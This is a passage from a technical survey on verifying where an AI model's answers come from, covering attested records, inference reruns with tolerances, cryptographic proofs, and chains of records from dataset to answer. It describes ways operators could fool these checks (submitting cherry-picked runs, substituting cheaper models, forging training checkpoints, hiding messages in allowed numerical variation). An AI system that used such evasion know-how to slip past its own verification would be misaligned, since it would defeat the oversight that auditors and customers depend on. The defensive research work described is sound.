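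This is still what the hospital needs for its dispute. Without a record, the operator could ask the model the same question several times, get an answer of 5 mg each time, and deny that the model had ever recommended 50 mg.

Auditors who want to check an answer by rerunning the model need a more detailed record than the hospital does. Sokolov explains that the record would have to include the generation settings and the state of the random number generator when the answer began, and that the second run would need the same numerical set-up.

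Randomness also lets an operator choose which record to show. To persuade a regulator that its model is safe, an operator could ask a difficult question 20 times and submit only the best answer, with a genuine attestation quote. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier publish nonces that soon expire and ask for records of whole sessions. An expiry time limits the number of attempts but doesn't prevent a few quick ones. A session record exposes repeated questions in the same conversation, but the operator could start a new conversation for each attempt.

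### Starting from the text alone

So far the hospital has kept the record with the answer, but often somebody has only the text. For example, a doctor might paste the recommended dose into an email, and a colleague might ask months later where it came from.

If the operator has stored its records under the hash of each answer, the colleague can hash the text and search for a match. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) specifies a certificate that would support this kind of check. A security chip signs hashes of the question, the response and the list of weight files, along with the quantization level and the version of the serving software. The device keeps these certificates in an append-only store, and a checker compares the hash of the claimed text with the response hash in the certificate. The paper gives no measurements of the certificates, and Vinjam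 has patent applications pending on several of the components it describes.

An exact copy of the answer would match, but changing a single character produces a different hash, and the search finds nothing. An email program could cause this by replacing a straight quotation mark with a curly one. Jin and colleagues print an example conversation with a similar problem. The answer shown to the user begins "No. You should not put the entire", while the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". As printed, the user's check would fail even though the advice appears to be the same.

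An operator could ignore spacing and punctuation when it computes the hashes, so that the search would still find text in which only those had changed. The search would still fail if somebody had changed a word or copied only one sentence, or if the operator had left the record out of its store. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the text came from somewhere else.

Another approach is to attach the record to the output. Under C2PA's guidance, a signed content credential for an AI output can link to the credential of the model that produced it, and the model's credential can list the training data. The output's credential can also include the prompt and details of the environment in which the model ran. The hospital could follow these links from the answer to the dataset if it trusted whoever signed the credentials.

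However, the credential is easy to lose. Images and videos can contain their own credentials, but a screenshot creates a new file without one. C2PA explains that text datasets cannot have a credential embedded in them, so it has to go in a separate file. The same is true of a plain-text answer. When the doctor pastes the dose into an email, the separate file stays behind, and the colleague who receives the email cannot tell that a credential ever existed. A watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider hides in a model's choice of words, can survive copying and light editing, but it usually identifies only the provider or model, not the exact weights or machine.

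## Can training or inference be checked without trusting the hardware?

An attested record requires the hospital to trust the companies that made the chips. Rerunning the model or proving the computation mathematically would not require that trust, and either could replace the attested record of the answer as evidence for the weights claim. Researchers have also tried both methods on training, with much less success.

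### Why a rerun gives different numbers

As in training, rounding makes the results depend on the order in which the GPU adds numbers. When a model answers questions, that order depends partly on other customers, because a server handles many requests together in a batch and the size of the batch affects how the GPU groups its additions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) adds that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, other customers' tokens can also affect which parts handle the hospital's. Results also vary between different GPUs, which *Hawkeye* (2026) attributes to details that manufacturers often leave unspecified, such as how the chip rounds.

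The differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in models that turn text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size moved individual numbers by about 0.0000001 at most in 32-bit arithmetic and by about 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU. With one 8-bit method, however, the other inputs in the batch changed the results by up to 0.03.

A tiny numerical difference can change the text if two tokens have almost the same score. Suppose the model scores "5" at 12.00004 and "50" at 12.00001. A change of 0.0001 could reverse their order, and the model would then continue from "50" instead of "5". Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different outputs, although it always chose the highest-scoring token.

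An auditor who had the model regenerate the hospital's answer would therefore accuse many honest operators. It works better to feed the question and the disputed answer into the model together and examine its scores at each position. A near-tie early in the answer then can't disrupt the rest of the comparison, because each score is based on the operator's text rather than newly generated text. This also takes less GPU time, since a GPU can process tokens in existing text three to five times as fast as it can generate new ones.

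### Choosing a tolerance

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a small record that makes this comparison possible. As a model runs, it represents each token by thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. Every 32 new tokens, the server saves the 128 largest activations from the last layer, which rounding disturbs less than small ones. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes. Saving all of that layer's activations for 32 tokens would take 262 KB in an 8-billion-parameter model.

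The checker recomputes the activations and compares them with the record. Computers store these numbers in a kind of scientific notation, with an exponent for the rough size and further digits for precision. The checker rejects the record if the exponents differ for more than 38 of the 128 values, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

| What differed between the two runs | Values with a different exponent, out of 128 |
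|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the software for one step of the model | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A hidden instruction to avoid the subject of poverty | At least 74 |
| A hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| The model | At least 125 |

With a limit of 38, Ong and colleagues had no false alarms and missed no substitutions. A limit of 25 would have flagged some honest operators, and a limit of 70 might have missed the instruction about tacos. However, they chose the limits after studying the errors in these same experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of how the method would perform elsewhere. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, and expected slight fine-tuning to be harder to detect than a switch to a different model.

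A more serious weakness for the hospital is that the record doesn't show that the model generated the answer. Karvonen and colleagues explain that an operator could run any text through the genuine model and obtain a valid record. A cheaper model could have generated "50 mg", with the genuine model only processing it afterward. The operator would still save money, because processing existing text costs less than generating it.

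### Repeating the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues address this weakness by checking how the server chose each token. Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. vLLM, a widely used serving program, adds a random number to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A checker who knows the seed can repeat this and measure how far the operator's token fell short:

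gap = (s₁ + T × g₁) − (s₂ + T × g₂)

Here s is the model's score for a token, g is the random number and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choices are. The first bracket is for the token that the checker would choose, and the second is for the operator's token. If they are the same token, the gap is zero. Suppose T is 1 and the checker calculates these totals:

| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
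|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| 500 | −2.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 |

The checker would choose "5". If the operator's answer has "50", the gap is only 0.05, which rounding might explain. The gap for "500" is 4.70, which would be very hard to explain by rounding. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens, so the method gives stronger evidence about the whole answer than about a single number in it.

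In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly distinguish a model quantized to four bits from the original within 300 tokens, about the length of one answer. Detecting when only the model's working memory was stored at lower precision typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Detection became harder when the researchers allowed for several types of GPU. For one model, the average gap no longer reliably distinguished a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, though other ways of combining the gaps did. Another company's serving software produced differences about as large as those from the lower-precision memory, and the researchers left that software out of their main definition of honest operation. Setting the tolerance therefore partly means deciding which differences customers should have to accept.

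The checker needs the weights, the seed and the operator's exact method of choosing tokens. Outsiders can get all of these for an open model on standard software. For a secret model, the developer would have to entrust the weights to an auditor. Customers can test an open model without a seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness. However, a dishonest operator could use the genuine model only for those requests.

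Without the operator's help, an auditor has only the model's text to examine. *API-TAIL* kept false alarms to at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services, but it often missed substitutions when the operator answered some requests with an earlier release of the same model. In one such test, with 200 requests, it detected the substitution 9% of the time when the earlier release produced 5% of answers, 33% when it produced 10%, and 73% when it produced 25%.

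Text-only tests also can't show why a service's answers differ from the published model's. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. Some of those services may have run a cheaper version of the model, but ordinary settings, such as penalties for repeating words, can also change its output.

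### How many answers to check

An auditor with a reliable test can check a random sample of answers instead of rerunning them all. Suppose 1% of answers come from another model and the auditor recognises every such answer it checks. The chance that 300 randomly chosen answers are all genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one substitution.

If s is the share of substituted answers, r is the chance of recognising one and n is the number of checks, the chance of finding at least one is:

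1 − (1 − s × r)^n

| Share substituted | Chance of recognising one | Checks | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 1% | 50% | 600 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3,000 | 95% |

The formula leaves out false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, 300 checks of an honest operator will produce about three flags. An operator who substitutes 1% of answers will produce about six, and the auditor could easily mistake one operator for the other. Rerunning the flagged answers on hardware like the operator's would help to tell the two operators apart.

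The operator also must not know in advance which answers the auditor will check. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and demands evidence only after receiving the responses. The operator must then prove how closely each response fits the claimed model, and the auditor combines the results from many requests.

A clean sample is weak evidence about the hospital's disputed dose, which could be one of the few substituted answers. But the hospital can ask an auditor to rerun the disputed answer if the operator kept a detailed enough record.

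### What exact reruns would change

If inference always gave identical numbers, the auditor would need no tolerance, and a single different token would show that something had changed. Thinking Machines Lab showed that serving software can do this on fixed hardware by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving program, have adopted this approach. The paper's own system generates tokens in the usual fast way, rechecks them and goes back whenever it finds a mismatch. The paper notes that only some tasks, such as audits, need repeatable answers.

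*EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial service built on exact reruns. When someone disputes an answer, independent parties run the model again and compare the results. Even one differing bit would make it hard to tell an honest disagreement from a dishonest one.

The auditor also needs software and hardware that calculate in the same way as the operator's. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two programs can each give the same result every time but give different results from each other. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that vLLM and Hugging Face's software already give repeatable results if the auditor has enough information about the original run and the software avoids one type of GPU operation. His emulator exactly reproduces results from several types of NVIDIA GPU, so the auditor doesn't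 need the same GPU.

Exact checks matter most against an adversary who studies how much variation the auditor allows. Cankaya warns that an operator could use that variation to hide messages in the output or run unreported work in the same batch. The hospital has little reason to worry about this, but an inspector enforcing an agreement between states has more reason to.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

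Repeating a whole training run takes about as much computation as the original, so researchers looked for ways to repeat only parts of it. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the model's weights) at intervals during training and records the data used between them. An auditor picks some intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the result is close to the checkpoint at the end.

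The checks take little compute, but their tolerance for error makes them vulnerable to forgery. A cheater who already has the final weights can invent a series of earlier checkpoints so close together that each step falls within the permitted error. In 2022 and 2023, other researchers showed that such forgeries could take less compute than honest training, and no one has found a general proof that a better tolerance would stop them.

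*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check what data a model was trained on. It relies on the model briefly fitting recently seen examples unusually well. If a developer claims to have trained on a set of clinical notes between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should be noticeably better at predicting those notes. The developer also commits to its random seed in advance, which limits its freedom to search for a convenient training run. The tests caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, but they might miss a new one. The auditor also needs the data and the checkpoints, which the developer may refuse to hand over.

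Later work addressed the tolerance for numerical differences. *Hawkeye* cites a 2024 method by Srivastava and colleagues that rounds intermediate results during training to stop small differences from accumulating, but an auditor still has to be able to repeat the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides fine-tuning and inference into blocks and records hashes of the values at their boundaries. The client can rerun a block inside a TEE and accept small numerical differences. This makes audits of secret models more practical, but it requires trusting the hardware again.

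For the data claim, partial reruns are therefore a useful supplement to an attested training record but not yet a replacement for one.

### How a proof of computation works

A proof lets the hospital check a computation without repeating it. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them like a hash. It then produces a proof that these weights, the hospital's question and the stated seed give this answer. If the answer came from other weights, the operator has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

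Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices, and a simple trick shows why checking can be much faster than computing. Suppose the operator claims that multiplying A by B gives C:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and uses them to combine the columns of B. The first row gives 5 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 17 and the second gives 23. Combining the columns of A with 17 and 23 gives 63 and 143. Combining the columns of C with the original 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, so C passes the check. If the operator had changed the 22 in C to 23, the first result would be 65 and the check would fail. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for recomputing the product.

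An operator that knew the random numbers in advance could make errors that cancel out. For example, changing the first row of C to 21, 21 still gives 63. So the operator must commit to its values before it learns the numbers. Modern proofs extend this idea to the whole model and derive the random numbers from hashes of the commitments, so the hospital doesn't need to take part.

A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim. A developer could therefore prove to the hospital that its answers came from the claimed model without giving anyone a copy, which whoever checks the answers by rerunning the model would need.

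### What proofs of inference cost

Proofs for language models have become much faster. Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need weeks to prove a 2,000-token answer, assuming every token needed its own proof. They also gave 803 seconds as its checking time for a 13-billion-parameter model, but Karvonen and colleagues give the same figure as its proving time. Karvonen and colleagues are probably right, since *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds to create a zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.36 seconds to check it.

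*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers a whole answer with one proof. On a single GPU, it took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, and 398 seconds to prove 16,384 tokens.

| System | Model | What one run covered | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388.3 s | 183 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB |
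| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | About 220 s | 18.8 MB per request |

The systems ran different models on different hardware, so their results in the table are not directly comparable. The FlashProve figures come from Solberg, whose own system competes with it, and the proving time is calculated from the speed he reports. Anthropic developed FlashProve, which hides the weights and handles a model with about 400 billion parameters. Its standard setting proves only that the model would choose one particular token after the passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random choices.

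Sable checks every token and the random choices, but its proof is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he intends the current version for open models. Checking the 4,096-token proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, which is practical for an auditor but slow for a customer who wants to check every reply.

Creating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same tokens with Sable's own serving software. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. That judgement is too strong given Sable and FlashProve, but proving every answer would still be very expensive for a busy service. If an operator proved a random 1% of its answers, Sable would add roughly 40% to 50% to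 its computing. The cost hardly matters for one disputed dose, since Solberg puts it at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

The bigger obstacle is that the operator has to serve a special version of the model. Sable's proofs work with whole numbers, so a program first converts the weights and replaces every calculation with an exact integer version. The converted Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions and was somewhat worse at predicting text. For two newer Qwen models, the converted versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. An operator who had served the original model could not later create Sable proofs for most long answers, because the two versions would soon produce different words.

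The conversion also complicates the link to training, because a training record contains the hash of the original weights, while the proof contains a commitment to the converted ones. Anyone can repeat the conversion for an open model and confirm that the converted weights came from the originals. For a secret model, the developer would also have to prove or attest the conversion.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that is faster but less certain. The operator commits to all the intermediate values, which takes only a few milliseconds, and reveals those along a path through the model. The client can check the revealed values in about 12 milliseconds. A single check can miss an error elsewhere in the model, so the method suits repeated audits better than a dispute over one answer.

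### Proofs about training

Proving a training run is much harder, because the proof has to cover every update to the weights. Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, took about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, 10,000 iterations would take about 104 days, and VGG-11 is much smaller than modern language models.

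Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer prove how well the finished model predicts test passages, without revealing its weights. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the passages, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them.

In tests on 512-token passages, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times come from measuring the operations separately, not from proving a complete model.

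Despite its title, the paper does not prove training in the sense the hospital needs, because two models trained on entirely different data could both pass. An auditor could test whether the model predicts a particular clinical note suspiciously well, which may mean it memorised the note, but a model can see a note in training without memorising it. No proof system can yet practically show that a large language model came from a stated dataset, so the hospital still needs an attested training record, such as PAL\*M's, for the data claim.

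### The chip and its location

Neither a rerun nor a proof shows which chip did the work or where it was, so those claims still need attestation, timing tests or an inspection. As a small exception, Cankaya suggests that rounding errors could serve as a signature of the hardware and software used, because different types of GPU round differently. This could expose an operator who claims to use one type but carelessly uses another. But if an auditor can emulate a GPU's rounding in software, a determined operator could do the same. And since GPUs of the same type should round identically, the hospital couldn't use the signature to identify the individual chip or its location.

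## How are the separate records joined, and where do the joints fail?

The hospital needs several records to trace the disputed dose, and different companies made them at different times. A verifier can join two records if the output hash in one equals an input hash in the next. Each record must also carry its own accepted hardware evidence that an audited program computed the hashes and a genuine processor signed them. Otherwise, a developer who never used the clinical notes could write a fine-tuning record with hashes that match the records before and after it.

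The companies do not need to trust one another's networks or storage. A developer can download a base model from a stranger, because an altered file would not match the original.

### One chain from dataset to answer

Suppose the base model's maker also kept a training record. The table shows a complete chain with invented hashes of four characters. (A real SHA-256 hash has 64.)

| Record | Made by | Input hashes | Output hash |
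|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Base model's maker | Text collection 71c4 | Base weights a90e |
| Fine-tuning | Developer | Base weights a90e, clinical notes 3d52 | Fine-tuned weights e8b7 |
| Quantization | Operator | Fine-tuned weights e8b7 | Quantized weights 25f0 |
| Answer | Operator | Quantized weights 25f0, question c613 | Answer 9a4d |

The hospital's verifier starts with the answer and works back:

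1. It hashes the question and the answer and checks that the results are c613 and 9a4d.
2. It checks the signature and certificates on the answer record's quote, and then the challenge.
3. It compares the measurements of the virtual machine, Intel's TDX module and the GPU with their reference values.
4. It confirms that the record names the expected operation and that the quote covers the listed hashes.
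5. It finds a record whose output is 25f0, the weights that produced the answer, and repeats steps 2 to 4 for that record. It continues in this way until it reaches the datasets.
6. It compares the dataset hashes, 3d52 and 71c4, with values from someone other than the companies that did the training.

Chantasantitam and colleagues describe joining PAL\*M's records in this way, for example by combining a fine-tuning record with an answer record. They timed each operation separately and used GPT-2 for training but other models for the later steps, so the results do not cover a whole chain.

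The records in a chain can be years apart. A quote from the original training run may list firmware that was current then but has known flaws now, and the verifier has to decide whether to accept the quote. A transparency log helps if it shows that the record existed before anyone knew of the flaw.

### When the served file is not the audited file

Suppose nobody recorded the quantization. This gap is likely, because an operator may quantize a model after the developer has finished with it. The training records end with e8b7, the file an auditor examined, but the answer record lists 25f0. The hospital still knows which file produced its answer, but no record connects that file to the training or the audit. The operator may have quantized the audited model or loaded a different one. The hashes can't distinguish these cases, because even a tiny change to a file produces an unrelated hash.

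The file's name may not reveal the change either. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a quantized or converted model often keeps the original's name, such as "Llama-3 70B checkpoint", even though it behaves differently. They add that quantization can make a model less accurate on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning, which could include calculating a dose.

PAL\*M can fill the gap with an attested quantization step. The record has the same form as one for fine-tuning, with the type of operation set to quantization. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B took 812.92 seconds with PAL\*M's measurements and 773.84 seconds without them, an increase of about 5%. Hashing accounted for 28.16 seconds and attestation for 0.92. The extra 39 seconds is trivial because an operator quantizes a model once and then serves it many times.

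In their test, Chantasantitam and colleagues used the quantization method AWQ and reported that no dataset was involved. But AWQ normally runs sample text through the model to decide which weights need the most protection, so different text could produce different weights. A verifier should require the optional dataset field in PAL\*M's definition for AWQ, unless the measured program includes the sample text.

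Auditors may be able to check the quantization step without trusting the hardware. Cesarano and Monperrus list quantization among the steps that repeat exactly, so an auditor with the fine-tuned weights could quantize them again and compare hashes. The auditor would need the same settings and software, and perhaps the same type of GPU, since AWQ's calculations on the sample text are subject to rounding. The auditor would also need access to the weights, which a developer may refuse.

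Even a complete chain does not make the audit result apply to the quantized model, so the hospital should ask for an evaluation record for 25f0 itself. PAL\*M can attest the hashes of the model, the test questions and the score together. Its MMLU test of Llama took less than nine minutes, so the operator has little excuse for relying on the old score.

### Split files, converted files and adapters

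A model's file hashes can change even when its weights don't. Developers usually publish large models as several files, called shards. Suppose the fine-tuning program hashes the weights as a single file and gets e8b7, and the developer then splits that file into four. The serving program hashes the four shards and gets four different values, none of which is e8b7, although the weights are the same.

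The two programs need to hash the model in the same way. They could both list the name and hash of each shard in a manifest and use the manifest's hash as the model's, but the results will match only if both split the model in the same places. They could instead hash each weight matrix together with its name, which gives the same result however the developer divides the model into files. The names are necessary because a hash that ignored both the names and the order of the matrices would stay the same if someone swapped two layers.

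Conversion between file formats causes the same problem. Some conversions only rearrange the numbers, and Cesarano and Monperrus say these typically give identical results each time, so anyone with the original file can check them by repeating them. Compiling a model for a particular serving system can change its numerical behaviour, so this step needs an attested record. PAL\*M's design allows for new operations, but adding one changes the virtual machine's measurement, so somebody has to audit the new version and publish a reference value.

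The operator can avoid some of these extra records by doing the conversion inside the attested server. The serving program hashes the original file while loading it, then converts it in protected memory. The answer record contains the original file's hash, and the program's measurement covers the conversion. However, the server has to repeat the conversion every time it starts, which would take almost 13 minutes for the AWQ quantization above.

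Adapters, such as those LoRA produces, add weights to a base model, so the answer record has to list their hashes as well as the base model's. The base model's hash must also match the one in the adapter's training record, because an adapter can behave unpredictably with a different base model.

An operator may quantize the base model and then attach an adapter that the developer trained on the unquantized version. A quantization record would account for the difference in base hashes, but possibly nobody has tested the combination. If the operator instead merges the adapter into the base, the merged file has its own hash, and the merge needs its own record.

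### Atlas, a system for joining records

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that collects and joins these records automatically. A program called the attestation client runs alongside each step in the model's production. It hashes every input and output, collects details of the software and settings, and signs a record with a key generated inside a TEE. The records go into a transparency log, together with the reference values.

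Atlas also binds the records to one another. When a step uses a dataset or model that has passed verification, the client places the hash of that input's record inside the new record. This hash fixes which earlier record the client accepted, so nobody can replace that record unnoticed. PAL\*M joins records by matching hashes, so a verifier has to search for the earlier record and may find two that list the same output. However, Atlas requires the earlier record to exist when the later step runs. If the maker of a base model publishes its training record a year late, a verifier can still match the weight hashes, but the developer's existing records will not contain the training record's hash.

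The prototype combines existing tools. The client writes its records in C2PA's format, stores them in an extended version of Rekor (a public log from the software-signing project Sigstore), and gets hardware evidence from Intel TDX. It connects to Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines. Spoczynski and colleagues used the prototype while fine-tuning two kinds of small model, BERT (a language model from 2018) and BGE reranker (which sorts search results by relevance).

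Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from generating records. Reusing earlier checks and running several at once cut verification time by up to half. They call these results preliminary and do not give the underlying running times. The results suggest that joining records adds little overhead for small models, but they are weak evidence about large ones.

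Atlas covers a model's history, not its individual answers, so the hospital would still need an answer record. The design does not address physical attacks or side channels, and it assumes the transparency service and the verifiers are honest. In the prototype, the verification program is part of the attestation client, which runs on the service provider's system, so a customer who distrusts the provider would need a separate verifier.

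Chantasantitam and colleagues raise two further objections to Atlas. It leaves the GPU's computation outside its trusted computing base, so an attested CPU could send the right data to a GPU that does something else with it. It also hashes whole files, which leaves large datasets open to the tampering that PAL\*M's multiset hash is designed to catch. They are describing a competing system, but Spoczynski and colleagues themselves acknowledge that GPU attestation support was a problem, and expected confidential GPUs to improve it. Now that these exist, combining Atlas's links between records with PAL\*M's measurements looks like a sensible next step.

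### Composable attestation and a working pipeline

A joined chain can contain hundreds of components, so a verifier would prefer to check one short proof. *Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, both at Dell, 2026) sets out the properties that such a proof should have. Proofs for two parts of a system should combine into one proof for the whole, and adding a component should not require attesting everything again. The order of the components should not affect the result.

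The main proposal uses a Merkle tree, which hashes the components, then hashes those hashes in pairs until only one remains. The program sorts the component hashes before pairing them so that their original order doesn't matter. But sorting means that two proofs can't be combined into a new one without going back to the component hashes. Suppose one part of a system has components with hashes 1 and 4, and another has components with hashes 2 and 3. The separate proofs pair 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, but a sorted tree for the whole system pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4.

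A proof that ignores the order of its components works for a list of software libraries, where all that matters is that each one is present. It works less well for a model's history, because fine-tuning a model before quantizing it gives different weights than fine-tuning it afterwards. In the worked chain, the hashes fix the order because the quantization record's input is the fine-tuning record's output. A composable proof would need to include those links as components to preserve the order. *Composable Attestation* contains definitions and algorithms but reports no implementation or measurements.

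The same researchers later presented a working pipeline built from existing tools, in a talk on 6 October 2026 at an event of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group (Sun and Evans, 2026). Marquez tracks which jobs read and write which data. Adapter software places these events in signed attestation tokens that follow the IETF's architecture, and Sigstore's tools sign the model files. According to the abstract, the pipeline uses attestation to control which steps can proceed, and it detected steps that were unverified or out of order. The abstract does not report overheads or identify the models or hardware.

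| System | What its developers built | What they left for later or did not report |
|---|---|---|
| PAL\*M | Separate records for data preparation, training, fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation and answers, with an attested GPU | Tests of a whole chain, training on many machines |
| Atlas | Linked records and a log, tested in fine-tuning small models | GPU attestation, detailed performance tests |
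| Composable Attestation | Definitions and algorithms | Implementation and measurements |
| OpenSSF pipeline | Data tracking, attestation and signed files in one pipeline | Overheads, model sizes and hardware |

### Models with many parents

Real models can have more complicated histories than the hospital's. A developer may use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so the new model descends from both the larger model and the training data. A developer can also merge several models by averaging their weights, and a hidden backdoor could come from any of them. The verifier has to follow every parent back to its own datasets, often through several companies.

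Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA, two established systems for recording how software was built, cannot represent such histories because they model repeatable steps with a single parent. This argument is too strong, since an in-toto record can list many inputs, and Atlas already includes a hash for the record of each verified input.

Cesarano and Monperrus's argument is stronger for decisions that leave no trace in a file. Suppose five fine-tuned versions of a model all fail a safety test, so the developer lowers the pass mark and releases the best one. Its training record would be the same if it had passed the original test. They therefore want the history to include test thresholds and other release criteria.

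Companies also have no agreed rules on what each should attest, in how much detail and for whom. Cesarano and Monperrus note that developers have commercial and legal reasons to reveal little, because licences may forbid disclosure, training methods may be trade secrets, and openness may expose developers to liability. Publishing only hashes does not remove the liability risk. A search like the one that could have identified models trained on LAION-5B also gives developers a reason not to publish records voluntarily. Cesarano and Monperrus expect that regulation or contracts will have to require some disclosures.

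The software that makes each record also depends on a large amount of other code. To estimate how much, Cesarano and Monperrus chose 48 open-source projects that together perform the main jobs in an AI system, from collecting data to serving a model. These projects directly declare 4,664 dependencies. Including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. The 48 projects themselves account for 82.6 million of those lines, so dependencies add nearly four lines for every line that an operator deliberately chose.

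No single server runs all of this code, so the total overstates what the hospital depends on for one answer, but it also omits indirect dependencies of software written in C and C++. A server's measurement changes each time the operator updates one of the measured packages. Somebody then has to publish a new reference value, though nobody can read millions of lines of code before each release.

Software can match the official hash and still be malicious. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the build system of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for calling language models, to publish a release that stole passwords and keys. If a server had loaded that release, the hash of its software would have matched the official one.

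### Retrieval, tools and other agents

A service may gather text from several sources before a model answers. Suppose the operator runs an agent that looks up a drug guideline, uses another company's tool to check for interactions, has a second agent summarise the patient's record, and reads notes it saved in earlier sessions. All four pieces of text go into the prompt that the final model uses to write the dose. The single chain is now a branching graph, and every branch can affect the answer.

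| Branch | What the record should include | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved guideline | Hashes of the passages, the search index and the model that built the index | The operator could deny that the agent used an outdated passage |
| Interaction tool | Hashes of the request and reply, with the tool's attestation | An impostor could send the reply |
| Second agent | The agent's own answer record | A cheaper model could leave out an allergy |
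| Saved notes | A hash of the notes and a version number that can only increase | The host could restore an old copy |

Retrieval also depends on the embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that the search can compare meanings. The search index works properly only with the embedding model that built it. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that if the operator updates the model but keeps the old index, the service keeps running but returns less relevant results, with no obvious error. They propose tagging each answer with the versions of the index, model, prompt template and filters that produced it, but say that mainstream serving software does not do this.

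Existing trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect only part of an AI agent system. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey from Imperial College London, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) describe an agent whose model, credentials and local memory can share one attested environment, while its retrieval databases and outside tools are wholly or partly outside it. They found no system that attests each retrieval from a database inside a TEE. They also warn that a host could restore an old copy of an agent's memory and the agent would still pass attestation.

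The survey covers several partial solutions:

- Omega runs agents on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, and checks each tool call against a policy. It does not fully trace results through long chains of agents.
- AttestMCP adds attestation to the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. It can help an agent confirm that it has reached the right tool, but not that the tool's reply is correct.
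- BlockA2A records exchanges between agents on a blockchain, which supports later audits across companies. It does not fully show that each agent ran the right software.

Forough and colleagues conclude that some of the hardware is ready for specific uses, but that no widely established system joins the parts. They list attestation across chains of agents as an open problem.

Agents' ordinary logs can't fill this gap yet. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys software that records what agents do and finds that the systems' descriptions do not show that the logs are protected from tampering. Whoever operates the agent could edit, shorten or reorder the log. The survey suggests signing only the log's structure (its events, the links between them and their order). This could reveal deletions without disclosing, say, a patient's details, but it would not reveal changes to an event's text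 unless the structure also included a hash of that text.

*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes signed events that each point to the previous one, including events in which a person approves an action. The hospital agent's final event would need to point to all four branches. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that when a branch crosses into another company, both companies need consistent records of what one asked the other to do. It adds that no standard for such records has yet been widely adopted.

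### What one unattested branch does to the answer

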